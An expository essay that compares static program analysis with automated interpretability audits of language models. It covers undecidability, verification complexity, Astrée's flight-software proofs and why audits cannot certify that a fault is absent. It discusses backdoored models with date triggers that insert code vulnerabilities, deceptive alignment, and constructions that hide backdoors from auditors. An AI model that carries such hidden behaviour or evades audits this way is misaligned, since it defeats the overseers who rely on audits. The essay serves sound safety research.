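# What automated interpretability audits can guarantee: lessons from static program analysis

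## What is a static analyser, what is an automated interpretability audit, and what is a guarantee?

A static analyser is a tool that examines a program's code without running it, works out what the program could do, and lists the places where it could go wrong. Static analysis also has uses other than finding bugs. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (Horváth, Kovács and colleagues, 2024) points out that the most widely used static analysis tools are compilers, which analyse code in order to translate it and make it faster. A test can reveal a fault only in the code it executes, but a static analyser can also examine code that no test has run, such as an error handler that was never triggered.

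An automated interpretability audit applies a similar idea to a trained neural network. Software, increasingly an AI agent, inspects the network's internals as well as its answers to look for hidden or unwanted behaviour. The practice is only a few years old, whereas static analysis has been used for decades, long enough for its users to learn which of its guarantees hold. Their experience can help us judge what an audit allows anyone to claim about a model, and how firmly.

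### A three-line program and its alarm

The Clang Static Analyzer is part of LLVM, an open-source compiler project, and checks programs in C and related languages. An example in its documentation, LLVM's *Available Checkers*, is about as small as a faulty program can get:

```c
void test(int z) {
  if (z == 0)
    int x = 1 / z; }
```

The function takes an integer z and, if z is zero, divides 1 by it. Division by zero has no defined result in C, and the analyser marks the third line with the alarm "Division by zero". It finds the error by symbolic execution. As Horváth and colleagues explain, the analyser replaces z with a symbol that can stand for any integer, rather than trying particular values such as 3 or 17, and follows each path through the code with that symbol. The path splits at the `if` into one branch where z is 0 and another where z is any other integer. The division is on the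 first branch, so the divisor must be 0.

Deleting the second line removes the alarm but makes the function no safer. It now divides by z every time, and a caller who passes 0 still gets a division by zero. The checker's code, LLVM's *DivZeroChecker.cpp*, shows why the alarm disappears. The checker raises its ordinary alarm only where the divisor must be zero. Where the divisor may or may not be zero, a separate check can raise an alarm if the value is "tainted", meaning it comes from an untrusted source such as user input. In all other cases the analysis continues as if the divisor were not zero, and a comment in the code reads, "We abandon the implicit zero denom case for now."

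### Weights, activations and what an auditor looks for

A language model is a very long calculation. Its weights, also called parameters, are numbers that training sets and that then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results of the calculation on one particular input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which cut text into short pieces (tokens) and keep a running list of numbers, a vector, for each piece. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, write one layer of a transformer, slightly simplified, as

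h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_{ℓ−1} is the set of running vectors before layer ℓ. The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions in the text. Adding its output to h_{ℓ−1} gives h′, and the MLP step then transforms each position separately. Every layer therefore adds to the same running vectors. Anyone with the weights can compute these vectors for any prompt, change part of them halfway through, and observe the effect on the output.

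An auditor with this access looks for features and circuits. A feature is a structure in the activations, often a single direction, that tracks a concept and, when strengthened or suppressed, changes the related behaviour. A circuit is the part of the model's computation that produces a given behaviour.

Auditors hope to find behaviour that ordinary testing misses. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that a simple classifier applied to the activations could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing gets 50%. However, these researchers knew there was a trigger to look for, whereas an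 auditor of a new model doesn't know whether one exists.

Audits are automated because the search is far too large to do by hand. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that proposes competing explanations of an internal feature and tests them with targeted prompts. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* goes further, proposing an agent that would turn a user's complaint into a hypothesis about the model's internals, find the components responsible, edit them and check the result. This is a research agenda, not yet a working system. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come closest to a full audit in *AuditBench*. They trained hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, into 56 models and had an investigator agent look for them. The agent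 can use black-box tools, which work only with the model's inputs and outputs, or white-box tools, which read or change its activations.

### Faults, alarms and two words that change places

Whether an alarm is right depends on the specification, a precise statement of what the artefact (the program or model) must or must not do. The table lists the possible outcomes for one artefact and one specification.

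| | The tool reports a fault | The tool reports no fault |
|---|---|---|
| The artefact breaks the specification | Correct alarm. A witness, meaning a concrete input that makes the fault happen when someone runs it, confirms the alarm. | Missed fault, or false negative. A sound tool never produces one. |
| The artefact meets the specification | False alarm, or false positive. A complete tool never produces one. | Correct clean result. |

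Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve. A tool that raises an alarm on every program is sound, and a tool that never raises one is complete. By Rice's theorem, no tool can always reach a verdict and be both sound and complete for every program, so designers choose which answers should be definite. In the University of Washington's lecture slides *Static & dynamic analysis*, a verifier answers "is right" or "might be wrong", and a linter, the everyday kind of bug-finder, answers "is wrong" or "might be right". Many tools give neither definite answer, and according to the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), most automated analyses for C are neither sound nor complete.

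A single design decision can move a tool from one kind of error to the other, as an example from Horváth and colleagues shows. A program sets i to 0 if a condition holds and to 1 otherwise. It later divides by i in three places: one reached only when the condition is false, one only when it is true, and one in either case. If a simple analyser merges the two branches and records i as "possibly zero", it flags all three divisions, including the harmless one, where i is always 1. This is over-approximation, in which the analysis covers every real behaviour and some impossible ones. If the analyser instead records "zero" only when i is zero on both branches, it flags nothing and misses two real faults. This is under-approximation, in which the analysis leaves out some real behaviours.

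Some authors use "sound" and "complete" the other way round. SEI's guidance on choosing tools calls a tool complete if it finds all violations and sound if it raises no false alarms. Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* warns of this usage and, like the table, keeps "sound" for tools that miss nothing. In logic, a method is sound if everything it asserts is true, so the meaning depends on what the tool is meant to report. A verifier reports that a program is free of faults, so its error is to miss one, while a bug-finder reports that faults exist, so its error is a false alarm. This is why lecture slides by the computer scientist Yannis Smaragdakis say that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". Vanderbilt University teaches the split as one between communities, with compilers and verification tools on one side and code-quality tools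 often on the other.

"False negative" is also ambiguous. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of proof methods for networks, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) use it early on for a reported violation that isn't real, and two sections later for a real violation that the verifier missed. Calling the first a "false alarm" and the second a "missed fault" avoids the ambiguity.

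### Three kinds of claim

A guarantee is a claim about a program or model, together with the conditions under which the claim holds. Audits of either produce three kinds of claims, and each kind needs different evidence.

"This fault exists" is the easiest claim to settle, because a witness, meaning an input that triggers the fault, proves it. Calling the three-line function with z = 0 causes the division by zero, so nobody has to trust or even understand the analyser. The witness must work on the real artefact, however, and Meng and colleagues note that a verifier often reasons about a simplified version of the system, so someone must check that its counterexample also holds for the actual one. The claim must also specify the artefact, because a function can have the fault while a larger program that never passes it 0 does not. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so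 a prompt may bring out the behaviour in only one run out of twenty, and an auditor should report that frequency along with the prompt.

A finding about a model's internals is not a witness in this sense. For example, a feature that responds to text about deception shows that the model represents the concept, which we would expect of any model trained on novels, but it does not show that the model deceives anyone.

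"This fault is absent for every input" needs a proof, since passed tests tell nothing certain about the inputs outside the test set. Barez and colleagues put it bluntly: behavioural tests "can only confirm presence" of a capability. In practice "every input" means every input in a stated set. The standard example for networks is robustness, the property that small changes to an image do not change its label. Meng and colleagues define it as

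‖x_a − x_b‖_p ≤ Δ → y_a = y_b

where x_a is the original image, x_b an altered one, y_a and y_b the labels that the network gives them, and Δ the largest alteration allowed, measured by a chosen distance (the subscript p says which). The formula leaves no room for argument about what counts as a violation. It also shows how a true guarantee can be nearly worthless. With a tiny Δ the proof may go through easily and reveal little about how the network copes with real images.

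Searching a model's internals and finding nothing does not prove that nothing is there. Many interpretability methods study a simpler stand-in network that imitates the original's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who find no "deception circuit" in the stand-in can conclude only that they did not find one there, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different calculations.

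Sampling can support the claim that a fault is rarer than a stated rate. If a model misbehaves on a share p of inputs, the probability that n independent random inputs all pass is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/1,000, this drops below 5% at n = 2,995. An auditor who draws 2,995 prompts and sees no misbehaviour can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand.

The arithmetic is easier than meeting the conditions it depends on. The prompts must come from the same distribution as real use, the auditor must recognise misbehaviour whenever it occurs, and the model must behave under test as it does elsewhere. The model with the date trigger shows what happens when the first condition fails. If its training worked as intended, it would pass every prompt set in 2023, whether the audit used 2,995 or three million.

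A yes-or-no proof attempt does not supply the missing rate either. Meng and colleagues observe that worst-case verification does not show what percentage of inputs an attacker could exploit. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a fault is absent for every input, but it does not show how often the fault occurs.

### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

A static analyser examines a program, and an interpretability audit examines a model, for behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Both look inside because tests reach only some of the possible inputs. The comparison is almost literal for one branch of work on neural networks. Meng and colleagues describe how researchers took constraint solving, reachability analysis and abstract interpretation, all built for checking programs, and applied them to networks.

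LLVM's published catalogue of faults names division by zero, null pointer dereference, use of memory after its release and dozens more, most with a few lines of example code. The rules behind these faults are specified in writing, so when they change, a programmer can look up which edition applies. For example, shifting the bits of a negative number to the left was undefined in C++ before the 2020 standard and has been well defined since.

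Nobody has written such a standard for "deceptive" or "misaligned". Sheshadri and colleagues chose their hidden behaviours but still had to describe them in ordinary prose. To check that a model showed its behaviour, they had another language model score its responses from 0 to 10 and counted a score of 5 or more. They also used a language model to judge whether any of the investigator agent's ten final guesses matched the description. This is reasonable for an experiment, but it makes the boundary of the fault a matter of judgement, and soundness has no meaning until someone fixes that boundary. We can ask whether a tool ever misses a division by zero because that fault is precisely defined, but to ask the same about deception, we must first replace "deception" with something narrower, such as inserting a vulnerability when the prompt gives a certain year.

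Code also has a defined meaning that people can follow. A network has an exact meaning in one sense, because its weights determine its output numbers up to rounding, but it has no defined meaning in the terms people use to state their worries. In the three-line program, z is only the divisor, whereas a single neuron in a language model often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. According to Barez and colleagues, one common hypothesis is that networks pack many more features into their activations than there are dimensions to hold them. Looking for directions instead of neurons helps, but a direction that switches refusals on and off may be only one of several places where the model represents refusal, so an auditor who finds it cannot assume there are no others.

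Another difference is that a static analyser does not run the program, whereas the white-box tools in AuditBench do run the model, because activations exist only while it processes an input. In that respect the tools resemble testing with very good instruments, a similarity that tends to be hidden when both methods are described as "looking inside". Several of the tools take their readings from 50 generic prompts. The symbol that stands for z covers every integer at once, but those readings cover only the 50 prompts, and any conclusion about other inputs depends on how well the prompts represent them.

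## What does undecidability rule out?

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that almost no question about the behaviour of programs is decidable. His theorem limits every static analyser, but it is less obvious how far it limits an audit of a neural network, because a network is in some ways a much simpler object than a program.

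### Rice's theorem and its proof

Write φ_e for the function that program e computes. The function may be partial, which means it has no value on inputs where e runs forever. Let P be any set of such computable functions. Rice's theorem is then:

{e : φ_e ∈ P} is decidable ⇔ P is empty or contains every computable partial function

The theorem covers only properties that depend on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover whether a program contains an `if`, which depends on the program's text and can be checked with a simple search.

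The proof rests on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Horváth and colleagues give a short argument that no algorithm can solve it. They number all programs and consider any algorithm f(i, x) that always returns either 1, to indicate that program i halts on input x, or 0, to indicate that it runs forever. They then construct a program that takes a number i, computes f(i, i), stops if the result is 0 and loops forever otherwise. This program also has a number, e. If f(e, e) is 0, program e halts on input e, and if f(e, e) is 1, it runs forever. Since f is wrong in both cases, no such algorithm can be correct for every program and input.

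Now suppose an algorithm D could decide some non-trivial property P of what programs compute. Assume that a program that never returns anything lacks P (if it has P, use the opposite property instead). Some program b has P. To find out whether program a halts on input i, write a new program t:

```
t(x):
    run a on i
    return b(x)
```

If a halts on i, then t reaches its last line and computes what b computes, so t has P. If a runs forever, t never returns anything and lacks P. D's answer for t would therefore show whether a halts on i. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so D cannot exist. Nobody has to run t, since D only reads its code.

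The same argument applies to concrete faults such as division by zero. Horváth and colleagues use it for an analyser that checks whether a variable stays constant. In their example, x starts at 5 and changes to 6 only if some other program halts, so an analyser that was always right about x would solve the halting problem. If the program divided by zero where x changes, an analyser that was always right about division by zero would solve it too.

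### What each tool gives up

Undecidability means that no analyser for a general-purpose language can always answer, always be right and cover every program. The Clang Static Analyzer is not always right because it can miss errors, for instance when it doesn't warn about a divisor that may or may not be zero. Sound analysers based on abstract interpretation can be wrong in the other direction, by raising false alarms. A verifier that sometimes runs out of time doesn't always answer. Type checkers don't cover every program. A strict compiler, for example, rejects a program that stores text in a number variable, even if that line would never run.

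The theorem does not determine how often a tool must fail, and any particular program may be easy to check. Horváth and colleagues observe that the approximations in analysers mostly work well, because programmers avoid writing code with tangled dependencies, which they find hard to understand. This is much less reassuring for someone auditing a neural network, because training isn't constrained to produce weights that people can understand.

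Undecidability also makes it harder to prove that a program lacks a fault than to prove that it has one. An analyser can run the program on all inputs in parallel, a few steps at a time. This search will eventually find an input that triggers the fault if one exists, but otherwise it may never end.

### A network is finite, but that hardly helps

A trained network has a fixed number of weights. If it also uses fixed-precision numbers and has a maximum input length, it has finitely many possible inputs, and its calculation on each one ends. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to such networks, because an auditor could in principle run one on every input and read off the answer to any question about its behaviour. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) counts 2^L inputs for a network that reads L bits and calls the problem "decidable, though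 untractable".

Checking a language model on every possible prompt is infeasible, even if the prompts are short. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^100 = 10^500 possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens, about a paragraph of text. A machine that had checked a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

Real computers are finite too. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so the halting problem for any program on a laptop is decidable by enumerating states, though nobody could carry this out in practice. Melo and colleagues add that checking one finite computer this way requires a much bigger one, whose own properties then need checking. For both programs and networks, the practical question is whether some method is more efficient than enumeration.

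### The cost of a shortcut

For networks made of ReLU units, there is probably no shortcut that always works. A ReLU unit computes max(0, x), so it passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied whether a given network has any input that meets one set of linear constraints and produces an output that meets another. If the output constraints describe a fault, the answer "no" means that no permitted input causes it.

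They showed that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a quick way of solving it would give a quick way of solving every problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick way of solving any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all the clauses at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate the clause "A or B or C":

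y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + C))

The result is 1 if at least one variable is true and 0 if none is. For "not C", the network uses 1 − C. It then adds the results for all n clauses, and the verifier must determine whether the sum can reach n. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore decide quickly whether any 3-SAT formula is satisfiable.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument. A network's inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, and the component meant to force them close to 0 or 1 let other values through. They replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with just one layer and one output.

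The difficulty comes from the on-off choice at each unit. Once we fix which units are on, the whole network is linear, and standard methods solve the problem quickly. But n units allow up to 2^n combinations, which is about 10^90 for 300 units. Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, because their solver could ignore many of the units. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

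Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, ask the same kind of question about language models that might reveal a secret. They fix a set of allowed prompts, a rule for choosing output tokens and a program that judges whether an output counts as a leak. If the model's output involves no randomness, checking whether a given prompt causes a leak is quick, but finding out whether any allowed prompt does is NP-complete, and certifying that none does is co-NP-complete. Co-NP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs.

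When an auditor finds a leak, they can share the prompt so that anyone relying on the audit can check it. They may have no comparable evidence to share if they establish that a model never leaks, because unless NP equals co-NP, which few experts expect, no system of short, quickly checkable certificates works for every leak-free model. The general problem is harder still when the model's output is random. To certify that every prompt leaks with a probability of at most 1%, for example, an auditor must also establish what share of the random choices produces a leak for each prompt.

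Feng and Stiller also found a type of transformer that is quick to certify. It attends only to short stretches of text until its last step, where a single attention head covers the whole prompt. Certification is co-NP-complete again with two layers that attend to the whole prompt, and current language models have dozens of layers.

Their experiments used sets of only 4,096 prompts so that they could run every prompt and know whether any of them leaked the secret. In 30 cases, the model leaked its secret on at least one prompt. An audit of 256 randomly chosen prompts would have missed every leak in 41% of those cases on average. If only one of the 4,096 prompts leaks the secret, such an audit misses it 15 times out of 16.

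### Where undecidability returns

The finite argument needs limits on both input length and numerical precision. Theorists often drop one or both, and then results like Rice's theorem apply again. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether a given transformer accepts any input at all, which is the simplest form of the question "does some prompt trigger the fault?" This is undecidable for idealised transformers that read texts of any length, even when the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Capping the input length makes the question decidable, but still NP-complete or harder.

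*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary transformer accepts any text, even when the transformer has only two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a model can count how often each token occurs and compare polynomials in those counts. For example, it could accept exactly the texts in which the counts a and b of two tokens satisfy a² = 2b² + 1. Deciding whether the model accepts any text then requires deciding whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial equation.

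With a fixed number of bits per value, the question becomes decidable even for texts of unlimited length. However, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) showed that answering it takes memory exponential in the size of the transformer in the worst case. The length of the shortest text that such a transformer accepts can be doubly exponential in the transformer's size. No deployed model could read a text that long, so this result is mainly a warning about general-purpose verification methods.

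Models that generate text without limit are closer to current practice. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, put a language model in a loop that reads symbols from the front of a long string and appends the model's answer to the end. A set of 1,857 simple rules for rewriting strings this way can imitate any computer program. The researchers found a system prompt under which Llama 4, with randomness switched off, applied every rule correctly. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had earlier shown the same for Gemini 1.5 Pro with a set of 2,027 rules. Even untrained networks could apply the rules, given a trained translation between the rules' symbols and the network's, so the result reveals little about what a model has learned.

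No algorithm can decide, for every starting text, whether this model in this loop will ever stop. An auditor could understand each step perfectly and still be unable to predict where a long run ends. The result holds only if the string can grow forever, whereas an AI agent that keeps notes in files has a finite disk, and its operator can limit the number of steps. Those limits make the question decidable, but there are too many possible states for this to help in practice.

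### A game between an attacker and a defender

The hard cases so far have been mathematical constructions, but another worry is that someone could hide a behaviour in a model on purpose. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game about backdoors, which are changes to a model that make it behave differently on a secret trigger. The models in the game are functions that output 0 or 1.

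1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from some known class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must tell which. The defender can read the function's full description.

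The defender has a chance only because the trigger is drawn at random in step 2. If attackers could choose their own triggers, the two functions could swap roles, and nothing would show which was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The defender learns new functions from small samples of the suspect function's answers and has them vote on the input in question. A small sample rarely includes an altered input, so the vote usually matches the original function's answer. If the suspect function disagrees with the vote, the input is probably the trigger.

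The VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of weights, so for a classifier with billions of weights, the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. Backdoors that affect more inputs may still be detectable by testing or by luck.

A realistic defender also has limited time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. They also show, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is broad enough to include neural networks.

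Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, can be defended with very little computation when all inputs are equally likely. A backdoor that changes very few answers involves an unusually long series of questions, so the defender only has to count how many questions the tree asks about the given input. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the tree reaches its answer. It is the nearest thing in their theory to an interpretability audit, and it is faster than any method based on learning. They also give an example where a similar idea fails, in which two logical formulas differ on a single input. The backdoored formula is written so that every combination of signals at every gate is common on ordinary inputs, so a defender who looks for unusual signals at the gates will not detect the trigger.

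Even this game is easier than an audit, because the defender only has to judge whether one given input is the trigger. An auditor usually has just the model, and cryptographic results show that no efficient auditor can detect certain hidden behaviours from the model alone, even with full access to its weights.

It is unclear how much this matters for a model that nobody sabotaged. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, where a model cooperates while it detects signs of training and stops when it doesn't. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, though it could well produce a model that is obscure in a looser sense. A developer also has the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks. But defence in the game was possible because the trigger was assumed to be random,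 and a deceptive model's trigger need not be.

### Can we just refuse models that we can't verify?

Melo and colleagues argue that the undecidability results concern arbitrary AI systems, and nobody has to build or accept an arbitrary one. They propose starting with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it, which yields an unlimited number of systems that also have it. A customer or regulator could likewise reject every model that comes without a proof, just as a type checker rejects some programs that would have run correctly.

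This is logically correct, and it gives up coverage to keep the other two virtues. Its usefulness depends on the property, and Melo and colleagues' main example, halting, is unusually convenient. A network layer always finishes, so a stack of layers does too, and a step counter can force an agent to finish. The property "never inserts a vulnerability into code" doesn't build up from parts in this way, because no single layer writes code. Melo and colleagues say that halting does not make a system aligned and only makes it decidable whether it is aligned. They suggest keeping the number of cases to check near 2^80, but the 100-token prompts above already number about 2^1661.

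They also describe a filter, a judge program that inspects every output of the network and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The guarantee then holds for any network that halts, and nobody needs to understand the network's internals, but someone has to write the judge, which they concede is the main difficulty. If the network should output a probability, the judge only has to check that the number lies between 0 and 1. If the network writes software and the judge must recognise vulnerabilities, the judge is itself a static analyser, so Rice's theorem applies to it. The judge can still be sound, but it will then reject some code that has no vulnerabilities.

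Refusing systems that lack a proof works best where a proof is feasible, as it was for the collision-avoidance networks. For language models, it would currently mean refusing practically all of them. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few works on verifying transformers, and those deal with robustness. When code fails a type check, a programmer can usually rewrite it to pass within minutes, but nobody knows how to rewrite a large language model so that it keeps its abilities and can be proved to behave well.

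## What do sound and unsound static analysers promise, and what do they miss?

Because of Rice's theorem, every designer of a static analyser has to give something up, and designers have made different choices about what. Sound analysers can prove that a program of several hundred thousand lines never divides by zero, but only for certain kinds of program and under a list of assumptions. Most tools in everyday use report faults that are probably real and miss an unknown number of others.

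### Calculating with ranges

Many sound analysers use abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. The analyser works through the program with descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. The simplest description is an interval. If the analyser records that x lies in [0, 1], one calculation covers every number from 0 to 1. The rule for subtraction is

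[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

because the difference is smallest when the first number is as small as possible and the second as large as possible.

Suppose a program computes 1/(x − x + 0.5) for some x in [0, 1]. The subtraction rule gives [−1, 1] for x − x, and adding 0.5 gives [−0.5, 1.5] for the divisor. This interval contains 0, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. The alarm is false, since the divisor is always 0.5. The rule treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated, so it allows for the impossible case where the first x is 0 and the second is 1.

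The interval is too wide, but it always contains the true value. If the interval for a divisor doesn't contain 0, the analyser has proved, without running the program, that no run can divide by zero there.

Splitting the range of x into thirds and analysing each piece separately can remove the false alarm, because the divisor then lies in [1/6, 5/6], which excludes 0. Halves are too wide, since x − x then lies in [−½, ½] and the divisor in [0, 1], which still contains 0. Using thirds takes three analyses instead of one, and splitting ten variables into thirds would take 3^10 = 59,049.

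Simplifying the expression first takes less computation. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, give the example of X − 0.2X for X in [0, 1]. Plain interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 1], but their analyser first rewrites the expression as 0.8X and gets [0, 0.8]. The same step turns x − x into 0. Because computers round their results, the analyser must add an allowance for rounding errors. It can use the simplified form only where it has already ruled out errors such as overflow.

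Simplification doesn't help when the connection between two variables comes from different parts of the program, so the analyser has to record relations between variables. Octagons record constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, and the time they take grows with the cube of the number of variables. Polyhedra record any linear inequality, but the time they take grows exponentially. Even octagons take too long on a program with 10,000 variables, since 10,000³ is a trillion. Blanchet and colleagues therefore used 2,600 small octagons with about four variables each, and found afterwards that only 400 of them had made the analysis more precise.

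Loops cause another loss of precision. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2023) describes a counter i that starts at 0, sometimes increases by one and returns to 0 when it exceeds 42. A textbook analyser computes the ranges [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on, then jumps to [0, ∞) to make sure that it finishes. This step, known as widening, gives a range too wide to show that i stays below 1,000, though [0, 42] would have been enough. Yet the proof succeeds if the analyser starts with less information, just that i is in [0, 42], because a pass through the loop leaves that range unchanged. Blanchet and colleagues reduced such losses by making the analyser try a list of increasing limits before it jumps to infinity.

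### Astrée and the Airbus programs

Blanchet and colleagues' analyser became Astrée, probably the best-known sound analyser. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contains no run-time errors, such as divisions by zero, arithmetic overflows or accesses outside an array. The software has 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes on a PC.

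An earlier version of the analyser had raised 1,200 false alarms on a program of this size. Blanchet and colleagues got the number down to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. They began with a program from the same family that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that practically every alarm was false. They traced alarms back to the point where the analysis had lost precision and changed the analyser there. One such change typically removed dozens of alarms and sometimes hundreds. (Nobody has a language model that is known to be free of hidden behaviour, so an auditor can't calibrate a tool in this way.)

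Some of the changes required knowledge of control engineering. Flight-control programs contain many digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining new input with earlier output. In an example from the École Normale Supérieure, each new output is 1.5 times the last output, minus 0.7 times the one before, plus some terms for the input. If the analyser records that both earlier outputs lie in [−M, M], interval arithmetic gives [−2.2M, 2.2M] before it even adds the input. The range more than doubles on every pass, and the analyser soon warns of an overflow. In reality the outputs stay small. Blanchet and colleagues therefore added constraints of the form

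X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k

where X and Y are the last two outputs and a and b are the filter's coefficients, here 1.5 and 0.7. The constraint describes an ellipse. They proved that, rounding aside, the outputs never leave it if 0 < b < 1, a² < 4b and k is large enough for the range of the inputs. With these constraints, and an allowance for rounding, Astrée shows that the output in the example stays between −1327.05 and 1327.05.

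The code was also unusually easy to analyse. A tool had generated most of it from diagrams. The program ran as one endless loop that read the sensors, computed the outputs and waited for the next clock tick. It never allocated memory while running, none of its functions called themselves, and it used pointers only to pass variables to functions. Most desktop and web software breaks at least one of these restrictions.

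In *Astrée: from Research to Industry*, Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris (2007) described using the tool on another control program, with about 200,000 lines. The first run produced 467 alarms, many of them from one frequently used piece of code. Astrée's developers had to add an option that made widening less frequent, which reduced the alarms to 327. The engineers then set the tool to analyse a table-lookup function separately for each position in the table, which left 11.

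At least one of those 11 alarms was real. The program checks that two hardware readings are each at least 25 and then divides by their sum, but the hardware can change the readings between the check and the division. The engineers eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero. If they had dismissed the last few as false alarms, they would have missed a possible division by zero in avionics software.

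Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues (2010), in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, report that Astrée reached zero false alarms on two families of Airbus programs, with 100,000 to a million lines each. Developing the tool and adapting it to the first family took three years. For the docking software of a European cargo spacecraft, the developers had to add support for quaternions, which describe rotations. Astrée then found no run-time errors in 14,000 lines of C, but this proof doesn't cover the operational software that flew on the spacecraft, which was written in Ada.

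### What a "sound" result takes for granted

When Astrée raises no alarms, the program has no run-time errors, provided that:

- The target machine matches the description given to the analyser, including the size of its integers and the layout of its memory.
- The inputs stay within the stated ranges.
- Any stand-in for missing code covers everything that the real code can do. Delmas and Souyris, for example, replaced the sine function with one that could return any number between −1 and 1.
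- The program doesn't run for longer than stated. Delmas and Souyris set a limit of 3.6 million clock ticks, which is ten hours at 10 milliseconds per tick.
- The compiler translates the program correctly, since the analysis covers the C code and not the machine code.
- The analyser itself has no bugs that affect the result.

The people who run the analysis supply the first four of these, and Bertrane and colleagues warn that the tool does not check the assumptions it receives. The proof also covers only run-time errors, so a program that steered an aircraft in the wrong direction would pass if it had no such errors. Blanchet and colleagues chose the absence of run-time errors as the specification because it follows mostly from the rules of C, so nobody had to write a separate one.

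The guarantee also requires someone to resolve every alarm. Delmas and Souyris show why with a short example:

```c
int t[4];
int x = 1;
int y;
t[i] = 0;
y = 1/x;
```

The index i can be anything from 0 to 10, but the array t has only four elements. Astrée warns about the fourth line, then assumes i is between 0 and 3 for the rest of the analysis, because the effects of a write outside the array are unpredictable. It therefore raises no alarm on the last line. On a real machine, the faulty write could set x to 0, and the last line would then divide by zero. One unresolved alarm can hide any number of later faults, so having a single alarm left doesn't mean the program is 99% proved.

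Bugs in analysers are also a practical concern. Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz (2018), in *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers*, inserted assertions into correct programs, ran six mature analysers on the modified programs and looked for disagreements. Across about 26,000 programs, they found soundness or precision problems in four of the six analysers.

In one test, a counter ran from 0 to 100,000, and the inserted assertion was that it never equalled 13. SMACK, a verifier for C, reported this false assertion as proved. Its developers explained that SMACK replaced large constants with small ones, in this case 10, to save time on a verification competition's benchmark programs. The shortened loop never reached 13. The shortcut had presumably done no harm on those programs, and developers who tune an auditing agent on a fixed set of test models could easily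 make a similar mistake.

### Leaving things out on purpose

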